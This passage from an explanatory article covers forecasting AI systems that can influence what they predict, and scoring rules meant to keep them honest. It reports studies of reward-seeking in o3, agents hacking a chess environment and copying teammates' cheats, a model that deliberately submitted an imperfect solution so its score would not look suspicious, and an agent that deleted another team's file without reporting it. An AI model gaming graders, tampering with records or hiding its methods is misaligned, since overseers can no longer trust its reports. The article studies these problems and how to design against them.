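- A model trained only on past data generalises to a setting where it has influence, and behaves differently there.
- Developers build powerful models by a method that does not use gradients.

### A model that searches for the best score

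Hudson illustrates the first route with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Among patients of a certain type, 90% die without the extra care and 20% die with it. With a Brier reward, some possible forecasts score as follows:

| Predicted chance of death | Extra care? | Actual chance of death | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
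| 20% | No | 90% | 0.42 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.87 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.58 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.35 |

No forecast is accurate here, because predicting a high risk lowers it and predicting a low risk raises it. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, just low enough that the patient gets no extra care. A model that searched for the highest score would predict 70%, and 90% of these patients would die.

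Ordinary gradient training would instead keep moving the forecast back and forth across the 70% threshold. When the forecast is below 70%, the many deaths push it up. Once it passes 70%, patients get the extra care and more of them survive, which pushes it down again. If each adjustment is small, the forecast is above the threshold about two-sevenths of the time, and about 70% of the patients die. This is much worse than always predicting 71%, but the training does not settle on the most harmful forecast.

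Hudson also ran an experiment in which a model's forecasts affected a decision. A simulated principal could take any of eight actions, each leading to one of eight outcomes. The model predicted the outcome of every action, and the principal was more likely to choose actions with better predicted results. Hudson let the gradient run through the principal's choice, so training could reward the model for influencing that choice.

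The model became very accurate about whichever action the principal chose, partly by steering the principal towards actions that were easy to predict. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's benefit levelled off. The problem reinforced itself, because the worse the model's prediction for an action was, the more it gained from steering the principal away from that action, and so the less it gained from correcting the prediction.

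This is outcome manipulation, although in a toy environment and with the incentive built in. The result shows that a model can learn to manipulate outcomes when given such an incentive, but not how often ordinary training would provide one.

In a second experiment, Hudson took models that had already learned to manipulate and removed the part of the gradient that ran through the principal's choice, which is equivalent to training on past data. Manipulation declined, but more slowly and less completely than when two slightly different predictions from the same model competed for accuracy. A company that finds manipulation in a forecasting model therefore can't assume that a little more training on past data will remove it.

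### Selecting the models that score best

Krueger and colleagues studied the second route, selection among models. They used *population-based training*, which trains several models side by side and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth.

In the first test, a model predicts two numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round and therefore easy to predict. The high forecast raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round but lowers it in the next.

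In the second test, a model plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the model half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the models to learn only from the current reward, so a model that worked as intended would defect.

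Ordinary training almost always produced the intended behaviour in both tests. With population-based training and a large population, the models often failed, making the high forecast in the first test and cooperating in the second. Failures were more common when selection happened more often. The reward was unchanged, but a model that had happened to improve its own future had a higher score by the time the program compared models, so the program copied it.

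Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site whose recommender predicts which article each user will click. Showing people a topic makes them more interested in it, and people visit less often when the site shows them little that interests them. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by modelling its users better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

In 20 trials with populations of 20 recommenders, selection made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with selection changed their users more than equally accurate recommenders trained without it. Below 60%, those trained with selection changed their users less, so only fairly accurate recommenders seem to have learned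 to improve their predictions by changing users.

These models changed the outcomes they predicted, without any sign that they planned to. The simulated users were built to respond to recommendations, so the evidence concerns the additional change that came from selection, not how easily a recommender can alter real people's interests.

A possible remedy is to move models between copies of the environment, so that when one model acts to improve its own future, the next model gets the benefit. Krueger and colleagues found that this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the ordinary level in both simple tests, although with small populations and very frequent selection the models still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work well in the news simulation.

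### A method that does not follow a gradient

One of Krueger and colleagues' experiments is also relevant to the fourth route. It used Q-learning, which in its simplest form keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. They again set it to count only the current reward, and they did not select among models. The algorithm still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

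The cause was a misleading correlation. When a model usually repeats its last action, most of its defections follow defection and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0. Cooperation can therefore look as good as defection, even though switching to defection would always earn more in the current round. The method could not plan ahead, but it arrived by accident at behaviour that earned more reward later.

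A forecasting system could make a similar mistake if it keeps a running record of which maintenance habits go with good scores. It may learn to keep machines in a predictable state, even though its developers meant to reward each forecast separately.

### Selection in the training and use of current systems

Population-based training is one of many ways to select among AI agents. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives examples from training and ordinary use. A training program can run many copies of a model and keep those that earned a reward, and a customer can give the next job to whichever agent completed the last one.

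Suppose the factory tries several companies' forecasting systems, gives each control of some machines, and keeps the one with the best forecasting record. Between two equally skilled systems, the one whose maintenance schedule happens to make breakdowns more predictable will have the better record. That schedule might involve excellent repairs, or it might let worn machines run until they fail, and the factory couldn't tell which from the forecasting record alone.

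*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how a habit can spread even if the reward never mentions it. The work applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the formula gives the change in how common a trait is from one generation to the next:

change in the trait's share = covariance of reward and trait / average reward

Suppose a model checks how its work will be scored in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts earn a reward 90% of the time and the others 60% of the time, so the average is 66%. The covariance between checking and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.048. If each round of training reproduces attempts in proportion to their reward, the share of attempts that check the scoring rises by 0.048/0.66, or about seven percentage points, to 27%. After ten such rounds it is above 93%. This happens whether checking causes the higher reward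 or is only correlated with something else that does.

*Trait Hitchhiking* shows the effect in a small artificial model that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The reward depended on each action's quality and not on whether the action had a particular trait. The trait became more common when high-quality actions tended to have it and rarer when they tended to lack it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test explanations they have mostly debated in words. If a forecasting system became more willing to interfere with events during training, a framework like this might help explain why. But it concerns how traits spread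 in general, and is not evidence that forecasters learn to manipulate outcomes or tamper with records.

### When past data cannot distinguish two models

The third route, generalisation, is the most relevant to a forecaster that developers train on past questions and then deploy. Suppose one model always reports its best estimate and another always reports whatever will earn the highest score. They give identical answers on past questions, because the honest forecast also scores best. They differ only when their forecasts can affect the outcome, which is after training on the past questions has ended.

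We therefore cannot tell from a good record on past questions which model we have. Such a record also does not make the score-seeking model likely, because many other patterns of behaviour would fit the same data.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same difficulty in language models. A model may aim for a high score from its *grader*, the automated process that evaluates its work, or it may aim to do what its developers want. These two kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders.

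They did this with invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of documents in which graders prefer double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The type of quotation mark doesn't affect how the code runs, so if each copy then tends to use the type its grader supposedly prefers, the model is *reward-seeking* to that extent. The documents described only what graders and users wanted, so that they wouldn't give the model examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

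It is important that the documents describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. In early trials with documents that described only one party's preferences, models often inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. A model that wrote code to suit the grader might therefore have been trying to help the user.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

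They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions tended to side more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users and leadership against each other, the results changed comparatively little, which suggests that training specifically increased the grader's influence.

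One test had higher stakes. The model had made a promise to a supervisor and could complete its task only by breaking it. This is how often two versions of o3 did so:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

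The late version was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it far more honest, while believing the opposite changed little. Its good behaviour seems to have depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. This is worrying for a forecaster, because it would then stay honest only as long as it expected honest forecasts to score well.

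Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flaws in tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results show reward-seeking, but not outcome manipulation or tampering with a record. The model behaved badly by breaking a promise to finish a task, but it did not change an event it had predicted. The results come from coding tasks and versions of o3 that lacked safety training, so we cannot infer from them how often the finished product behaved this way. Some models also recognised similar questions as tests and sided with users because they thought graders would reward that, which could make reward-seeking look weaker than it is.

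The effect does not seem to be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. This was a training course project, and one negative result on a different model doesn't refute the o3 findings, but it counts against the idea that this kind of training always produces reward-seeking.

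Variety in the training tasks could be one reason for the difference. Working out what the grader rewards is useful on almost every task, while a trick specific to one type of task helps only on that type. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to show that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, even if it is very unlikely at the start. The less likely it is at first, the more variety is needed, and the relationship is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. The toy model does not establish whether this explains the Olmo results. Forecasting models train on questions about many subjects, so it would be worth testing the explanation on them directly.

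### What models do without saying so

A model may think about its grader without writing anything about it. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's studies of its own models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one.

The evidence for Claude Fable 5 is stronger because it involves an intervention. The model represented easily exploited environments differently from those that were hard to exploit, and this difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward. This suggests that the model was using that representation, not merely storing it.

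In one case, a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution. In its written reasoning, it explained that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It hid how it got its score, though it did not change the answers or the recorded score. A forecaster that caused the events it predicted could similarly make a few deliberate mistakes so that its record looked more natural.

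### Agents that tamper with the test

Some agents change the record that decides whether they have succeeded. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly and hacked the environment in 88% of its games, in at least one case by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack the environment in 36% of 123 games.

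Editing the stored position is like deleting a breakdown from the factory's log. But the models were given a task they couldn't complete without cheating, which presumably made them much more likely to cheat than they would be on an ordinary task.

Gray Swan, a security start-up, measures cheating on more ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate Faisal reports is 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

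Such large differences suggest that agents can be made capable without cheating often, but they don't show which part of each company's training was responsible.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than tampering. Faisal explains that it covers interfering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. The agent did free the space, so this resembles loss shifting more than a false record, though it also involved some concealment. We therefore cannot infer from a model's overall cheating rate how often it would alter a failure log. The tests also do not measure whether it would change an event to make a forecast come true.

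Cheating rates also depend on what agents see other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with an automated check and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

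Cheating still spread after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, with 34% of agents cheating. It also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Vaid's agents made failed work pass as successful, which in the factory would be concealment. The experiments changed only what agents saw, not their training, so agents can pick up cheating from one another and carry it to a new problem without being trained further. If a factory runs several AI agents with a shared log, testing each agent alone could therefore greatly underestimate the problem.

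People have reported similar behaviour in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 87 of them as faking a measurement and 45 as tampering with tests. It rated almost four-fifths of all the incidents as negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks went well. The reports do suggest that tampering also happens outside laboratories.

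### From cheating on a test to changing an event

This evidence could mean that agents have learned a collection of separate tricks, each useful on certain tasks, or that they have acquired a more general tendency to do whatever scores well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* leans towards the second explanation. It describes the misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to "fitness-seeking", a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations.

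The difference matters for forecasters because a model that generally looks for ways to raise its score might consider loosening a bolt as soon as it had both a forecast to protect and control of the machine, while one that has only learned to fake software test results may never do so. The o3 results support the more general reading, at least for coding, but the failure to reproduce them with Olmo is a reason for caution.

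However, none of these experiments with language models rewarded a model for forecasting an event that it could also influence. The closest evidence comes from Hudson's simulated decisions and Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where small models learned to make outcomes easier to predict. The evidence from large language models is mainly about tampering with graders, tests and records. In the factory, tampering with the failure log is therefore a better-supported worry than sabotaging a machine to make a forecast come true, and it is also easier for a software agent to do. Sabotage is a plausible extension of the same behaviour, but these experiments have not demonstrated it.

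## Payment rules that discourage harmful interference

In the experiments, o3's behaviour depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a reward, so the factory's owner may be able to discourage interference by changing the reward. The right change depends on whether the system can act on the machines or only advise the people who run them.

### Making the forecaster share the loss

A simple way to discourage sabotage is to subtract a fixed amount, *k*, from the Brier reward whenever the harm occurs. (The calculation here is an illustration, not a published result.) The reward becomes

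1 − (*q* − *x*)² − *kx*

The deduction depends on whether the machine fails and not on the forecast, so a system that cannot affect the machine still does best by reporting the true probability, *p*. Its expected reward is then

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − *kp* = 1 − (1 + *k*)*p* + *p*²

The expected reward changes with *p* at the rate 2*p* − (1 + *k*). If *k* is at least 1, the expected reward falls as *p* rises from 0 to 1, so the system always loses when a failure becomes more likely. If *k* is less than 1, the expected reward falls until *p* reaches (1 + *k*)/2 and then rises.

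| Chance of failure | Expected reward with no deduction | With *k* = 0.5 | With *k* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.9525 | 0.9275 | 0.9025 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

A deduction of 0.5 is enough to protect a machine that rarely fails, but the system would still gain by breaking one that already has a 70% chance of failing. With a deduction of 1, the system never gains by breaking a machine.

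The same threshold applies if the system acts after it has reported. Its expected reward changes with *p* at the rate 2*q* − 1 − *k*, which cannot be positive when *k* is at least 1. Under the plain Brier reward, the system could report that failure is certain, cause the failure and collect the full reward of 1, but with *k* = 1 it would earn 0 for doing this.

A deduction that stops sabotage may still be too small to encourage repairs. Suppose the owner pays $100 for each unit of reward, so *k* = 1 deducts $100 for every failure. A repair that lowers the monthly risk from 5% to 3% then saves the owner $400 on average but adds only $3.84 to the system's expected reward. A deduction of $20,000 per failure would give the system about as much reason to prevent failures as the owner has. The owner can also choose a deduction between these two, which would leave the system with part of each loss,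 as partial cover does for an insurance customer.

Like an insurer, the system now bears part of the loss and so has a reason to conceal it. Suppose it forecast a 70% chance of failure and the machine failed. Under the plain Brier reward, deleting the failure from the log would lower its reward from 0.91 to 0.51, because the forecast would look worse. With *k* = 1, deleting it raises the reward from −0.09 to 0.51. The plain rule already rewarded the system for deleting failures it had thought unlikely, but with the deduction, deleting almost any failure raises its reward. The owner therefore needs a record that the system cannot edit. The deduction also doesn't discourage the system from slowing a machine down and making orders late, unless late orders count as a loss too.

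### Why protection costs more with many forecasters

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call a payment rule *principal-aligned* if it gives forecasters no incentive to take actions that are bad for the principal. They characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property. For a yes-or-no event, the rule must never pay a forecaster more when the harm occurs than when it doesn't, whatever the forecast. The Brier reward meets this condition when *k* is at least 1.

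Shi and colleagues show that with *n* forecasters, a principal-aligned rule may in the worst case cost the principal on the order of *n* times as much as a rule without this protection. The way prediction markets pay people helps explain the extra cost.

In the kind of market that Chakraborty and Das studied, each forecaster receives the score of their new forecast minus the score of the previous one. When these payments are added up, the scores in between cancel out, so the principal pays only for the improvement from the opening forecast to the final one, however many people take part.

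Suppose the current forecast is a 20% chance of failure and another system raises it to 50%. With the Brier reward, that system gains 0.39 if the machine fails and loses 0.21 if it doesn't, so it is 0.60 better off if the machine fails than if it doesn't. Subtracting *k* from every score doesn't change these amounts, because *k* cancels when the old score is subtracted from the new one.

The owner would have to charge the second system separately if a failure occurred. The charge must be fixed in advance, because a charge that rose with the system's forecast would give it a reason to understate the risk. To cover a possible rise from 20% to 100%, the charge has to be 1.6. A system that believes the chance is 50% would then expect to lose 0.71 by taking part, and an expert in the same position would demand at least that much up front. Each additional forecaster would need a similar payment,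 whereas the ordinary market pays only once for the total improvement.

Shi and colleagues find a similar overpayment when the principal's preferences are uncertain and when forecasters can take only certain actions. A company could reduce the cost by using the expensive rule only for people who can cause the harm. Outsiders with no access to the machines could trade in an ordinary market, as long as employees could not trade through those outsiders.

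### Workers who predict their own effort

A programmer who helps estimate how long a job will take can also decide how hard to work on it. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) models a worker who shares what she knows with a manager. The manager then predicts when the job will be done, and the worker chooses whether to work at full speed or more slowly.

One seemingly reasonable pair of scores gives the manager the most when the prediction is exactly right, and gives the worker twice the predicted time minus the actual time. The worker always gains by finishing sooner, but she also gains by making the manager expect a long job. Together they can do better still if they agree on a long estimate and the worker then takes exactly that long.

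Bacon and colleagues characterise the scores that avoid these problems. If *m* is the predicted number of days and *t* the actual number, one such score for a job that takes less than ten days is

100 − 20*t* + 2*tm* − *m*²

Both people receive this score. For any actual time, it is highest when the prediction is right, and for any prediction, it falls as the job takes longer. If the time is uncertain, the best prediction is the average. Here are the scores for a job that needs four days, with the manager's original score set at 10 minus the squared error:

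| Predicted time | Actual time | Original scores (manager + worker) | New score for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 days | 4 days | 10 + 4 = 14 | 36 |
| 6 days | 4 days | 6 + 8 = 14 | 32 |
| 6 days | 6 days | 10 + 6 = 16 | 16 |

Under the original scores, the pair earn the most by padding the estimate and wasting two days, whereas under the new score they earn the most by estimating honestly and working promptly. Bacon and colleagues note that their result also follows from a generalised version of Shi and colleagues' result, with a suitable choice of what the company values.

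The model assumes that nobody can declare a job finished when it isn't. This rules out hiding unfinished work, which would otherwise be rewarded because the new score always favors an earlier finish. In a software company, the assumption is only as reliable as the tests used to decide when a program works.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody has read

*Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points out that in the model of Shi and colleagues, the principal only observes what happens and makes payments. But people usually ask for a forecast to help them make a decision, so a forecaster can change events through its advice alone.

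Hudson traces the concern about oracles that influence events to Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017). Their proposals included the *counterfactual oracle*, which is rewarded only for forecasts that nobody reads before the result is known. A random draw decides whether each forecast is sealed until then or goes to its readers. A sealed forecast cannot influence anyone, so the oracle does best by reporting what would happen if nobody read it.

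In Hudson's intensive care example, doctors give extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%, which cuts their actual risk from 90% to 20%. A system that maximised its Brier reward would predict exactly 70% for every patient, so they would get no extra care and 900 out of 1,000 would die. A counterfactual oracle would predict 90%, so every patient whose forecast the doctors read would get the extra care.

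However, sealing forecasts causes avoidable deaths. If the hospital seals 5% of them and treats those patients as it would have without a forecast, 45 of those 50 patients die instead of ten. This is far better than 900 deaths in total, but few hospitals would knowingly accept 35 avoidable deaths to keep forecasts honest. Sealing fewer forecasts would save lives but leave less data for training.

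A counterfactual forecast also leaves out the effect of people reading it, so it may differ from what its readers should expect. In Chan's model, the counterfactual forecast for the candidate with complacent supporters would be a 90% chance of winning, even though publishing that number lowers the chance to about 64%. This is less of a problem for warnings, since a good response to the Ebola outbreak would not have counted against the researchers who warned of 1.4 million cases under this rule.

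### Forecasts for each possible action

The principal can ask for a separate forecast for each possible response, instead of asking what would happen if nobody responded. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a much simplified epidemic. If forecasters predict many infections, the government imposes social distancing and there are few. If they predict few, it does nothing and there are many. No single forecast can be right, but forecasters can be right if they give two, predicting many infections without distancing and few with it.

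This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it is conditional on. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables influence which, this is the only case in which a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist. In the epidemic example, the condition fails if the forecast also frightens people into staying at home without waiting for the government. The forecasters would then have to make their forecasts conditional on that behaviour too.

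Conditional forecasts create a new problem, because the principal takes only one action and can check only the forecast for that one. Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed how a forecaster can exploit this. Suppose the factory can keep an old pump, which has a 25% chance of getting through the year without a breakdown, or buy a new one, which has a 50% chance. The owner will choose whichever pump has the better forecast. With a Brier reward, the system's options include these:

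| Forecast for the old pump | Forecast for the new pump | Owner's choice | System's expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 50% | New pump | 0.75 |
| 25% | 20% | Old pump | 0.8125 |

The false forecast earns more because the old pump's failure is easier to predict. The forecast for the old pump is correct, so the system's record will look excellent, and nobody will find out that the other forecast was false.

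In the intensive care unit, the same trick could kill patients. An honest system would predict a 20% chance of death with extra care and a 90% chance without it. The hospital would give the extra care, and the system's expected reward would be 0.84. If the system falsely predicted a 95% chance of death even with extra care, the hospital would withhold the care, and the system's expected reward would rise to 0.91.

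Othman and Sandholm proved that when the principal takes the action with the highest predicted chance of success, no *symmetric* scoring rule gives the predictor good incentives. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, as the Brier reward does. They also constructed a working rule, which treats success and failure differently. A market with several traders doesn't solve the problem, because a trader can still gain by exaggerating.

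The owner could remove the incentive to steer by sometimes choosing at random. In 2011, Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed giving every action some chance of being chosen and dividing the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the owner picks the pump with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. When the owner picks the second pump, the system's score is multiplied by ten, which exactly makes up for how rarely that happens. The system's expected reward is the sum of its expected scores for both pumps, whichever one the owner prefers, so it gains nothing by changing the owner's mind.

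This is reasonable for pumps but much less so for intensive care, where the hospital would have to withhold care from one patient in ten. Hudson adds that people may not be able to commit to a terrible action just because a random draw selects it, and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. Making the bad choices very rare does not help much in machine learning, because training would need enormous amounts of data to include any of them.

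### Paying the adviser with shares

The principal can also pay the adviser according to how well things turn out. Oesterheld and Conitzer studied this approach for a single expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. They showed that a *decision scoring rule* can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the best action and its average value to the principal, but not anything else about the result, such as the probability of a particular breakdown.

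This limit comes from the same conflict as before. In one example, the best action has many equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always leads to the same outcome. Any reward for predicting the details of the outcome would favour the bad action, because its outcome is easier to predict.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every decision scoring rule without this flaw amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. Suppose the new pump would save the factory $30,000 on average and the old one $20,000, and each share pays $1 for every $10,000 saved. The owner sells the first share for $0.10, the second for $0.20, and so on. If the system recommends the new pump, each share is worth $3, so the system buys about 30 and expects to make $43.50. If it recommends the old pump, each share is worth $2, so it buys about 20 and expects to make $19. It therefore recommends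 the better pump, and the owner can estimate how much that pump will save from the number of shares the system buys.

Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when there are several experts, the rules should not let anyone sell shares short and so profit if the project goes badly. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's corporate market, the employees who sabotage the project are those who bet against it.

Hudson objects that this method requires the owner to put a value on outcomes, which is often difficult, and that it can fail if the outcome affects the owner's values or ability to report them. For example, a system that earns more when the owner reports being satisfied might try to bribe or threaten the owner. This is a serious objection for a powerful AI system. However, the owner has to value only the outcome that happens, which may be easier than comparing detailed forecasts of everything that might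 happen after each choice.

Boeken and colleagues found a way to reward some accuracy as well, if the principal knows that any two actions differ in expected value by more than a certain amount. The forecaster receives the value of the outcome plus an accuracy bonus no larger than that amount, so the bonus cannot make a worse action more attractive than a better one.

For example, suppose the system's reward is 1 for a year without a breakdown and 0 for a year with one, plus a bonus of 0.1 times the Brier reward. If the system forecasts honestly and the owner buys the new pump, its expected reward is 0.575, with 0.5 from the outcome and 0.075 from the bonus. If it steers the owner to the old pump, its expected reward is only about 0.331. The owner therefore gets the better pump and an honest forecast for it, though not necessarily an honest forecast for the other pump. If the two pumps might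 be almost equally good, the bonus has to be tiny.

### Penalising only avoidable error

The steering problem arises because ordinary scores reward a forecaster for facing an easy question. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected squared error is

(*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster can reduce the first part to zero by being honest. The second part is the uncertainty that remains after an honest forecast, and the forecaster can reduce it only by changing the event. Boeken and colleagues propose charging the forecaster only for the first part.

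Nobody knows *p*, but the principal can estimate the avoidable error from several similar cases. If there are *n* cases with the same action and forecast, and the event happens in a share *d* of them, the estimate is

(*d* − *q*)² − *d*(1 − *d*)/(*n* − 1)

Suppose the system predicts a 90% chance of death for each of 100 patients and 85 of them die. The penalty is 0.0025 − 0.0013 = 0.0012. A single penalty depends partly on luck and may be negative, but an honest forecaster's average penalty is zero, whether the event is easy or hard to predict.

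In the intensive care unit, the system no longer gains by claiming that extra care is useless, but it doesn't lose by it either. If the hospital believes the lie and withholds the care, the forecast of 90% without care is accurate and the average penalty is zero. In a later talk, Boeken (2026) separates the problem of getting correct forecasts from that of aligning the forecaster with the interests of whoever acts on them, and this penalty addresses only the first.

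The earlier bank run example shows the same limit. The newspaper's system would now lose slightly by exaggerating a 90% risk to 100%, but it would have no incentive to choose one of the two fixed points, 10% and 90%, over the other. The newspaper would also need several comparable banks with the same forecast to calculate the penalty.

### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's solution is to make two forecasters compete. Each makes a forecast for every possible action, and the principal then chooses one. Each forecaster receives its own score for that action minus the other's score. How easy the result is to predict affects both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the choice toward a predictable action or by making the result harder to predict.

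The hospital also needs a rule for disagreements. In the version Hudson proves first, it believes the more favourable forecast for each option. Suppose both systems know the true probabilities and correctly predict that 90% of patients will die without extra care. They might say the following about patients who get it:

| System A: deaths with extra care | System B: deaths with extra care | What the hospital does | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
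| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | Gives extra care | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 95% | Withholds it | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 95% | Gives extra care | 0.5625 | −0.5625 |

If both systems forecast dishonestly, either can gain by forecasting honestly instead, because the hospital will then give the extra care and the other system's forecast will be badly wrong. If one system makes a bad option look too good and the hospital chooses it, the other gains by having forecast that option's outcome honestly. Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing its forecasts, the principal takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. The principal doesn't need to put a number on every outcome for this to hold. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum competition works for every set of preferences the principal might have.

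An untested forecast can still be wrong, but not by too much. If one system is far too pessimistic about an option, its rival can make the option look good enough to be chosen and then profit from the difference. Hudson gives another rule that rewards honesty about every option by always choosing one on which the forecasters disagree, but a tiny error by either forecaster could then lead the hospital to a terrible option. A safer way to learn more is to choose at random among only the options that the principal finds acceptable.

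The method also works for long lists of options. The owner can split 1,000 maintenance schedules into two halves, ask which half would lead to the better result, and repeat with that half. About ten comparisons are enough to find the best schedule. A long list lets the owner describe each option in detail, which is useful because a vague option leaves room for influence. If the owner asks only about "a new pump", the forecast may still affect which pump the owner buys.

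In the simulation where Hudson's model had learned to steer the principal, models that were instead trained to compete became more accurate across all eight actions, and the principal's benefit kept rising. This result supports the theory, but the simulation was small and artificial.

### When the forecasters know different things

Hudson's proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If one is poorly informed, the other can again have an incentive to steer the decision. Suppose the hospital averages the forecasts of systems A and B, which also works in theory when both systems are well informed, but B knows nothing and predicts 50% for everything. If A is honest, the hospital gives the extra care and A expects to beat B by 0.09. If A falsely claims that 95% of patients die with the care, the hospital withholds it and A expects to beat B by 0.16.

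Using two copies of the same model gives both predictors the same information. But Hudson's longer account, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, explains that each copy must treat the other's forecast as fixed, even though the two will probably make the same choice. If a copy assumes that the other will lie whenever it does, it has no reason to expect a gain from telling the truth. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a model treats the other copy's forecast as fixed.

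The problem is even harder when the forecasters have private information. The hospital's choice depends on both systems' information, so it reveals something about what the other system has. Each system has an incentive to forecast what will happen given that the hospital chooses this option, which may differ from its honest estimate. Hudson searched for a rule that would solve this and came to doubt that one exists. Repeated public forecasts might bring the systems to the same beliefs, but Hudson has not proved this, and a system might give false forecasts early on to mislead its rival.

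Some disagreement between predictions may still help in training. When Hudson tried to remove manipulation that a model had already learned, two slightly different predictions from the model worked better than two identical ones. Hudson suggests this is because the more accurate prediction could then receive a higher reward if the hospital, or other principal, chose the action it was right about.

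### Forecasters who collude or act for themselves

These rules make different assumptions about what forecasters know and what they can do. The table lists the main weaknesses:

| Payment rule | What it needs | What forecasters could do together | What a forecaster that can act could gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
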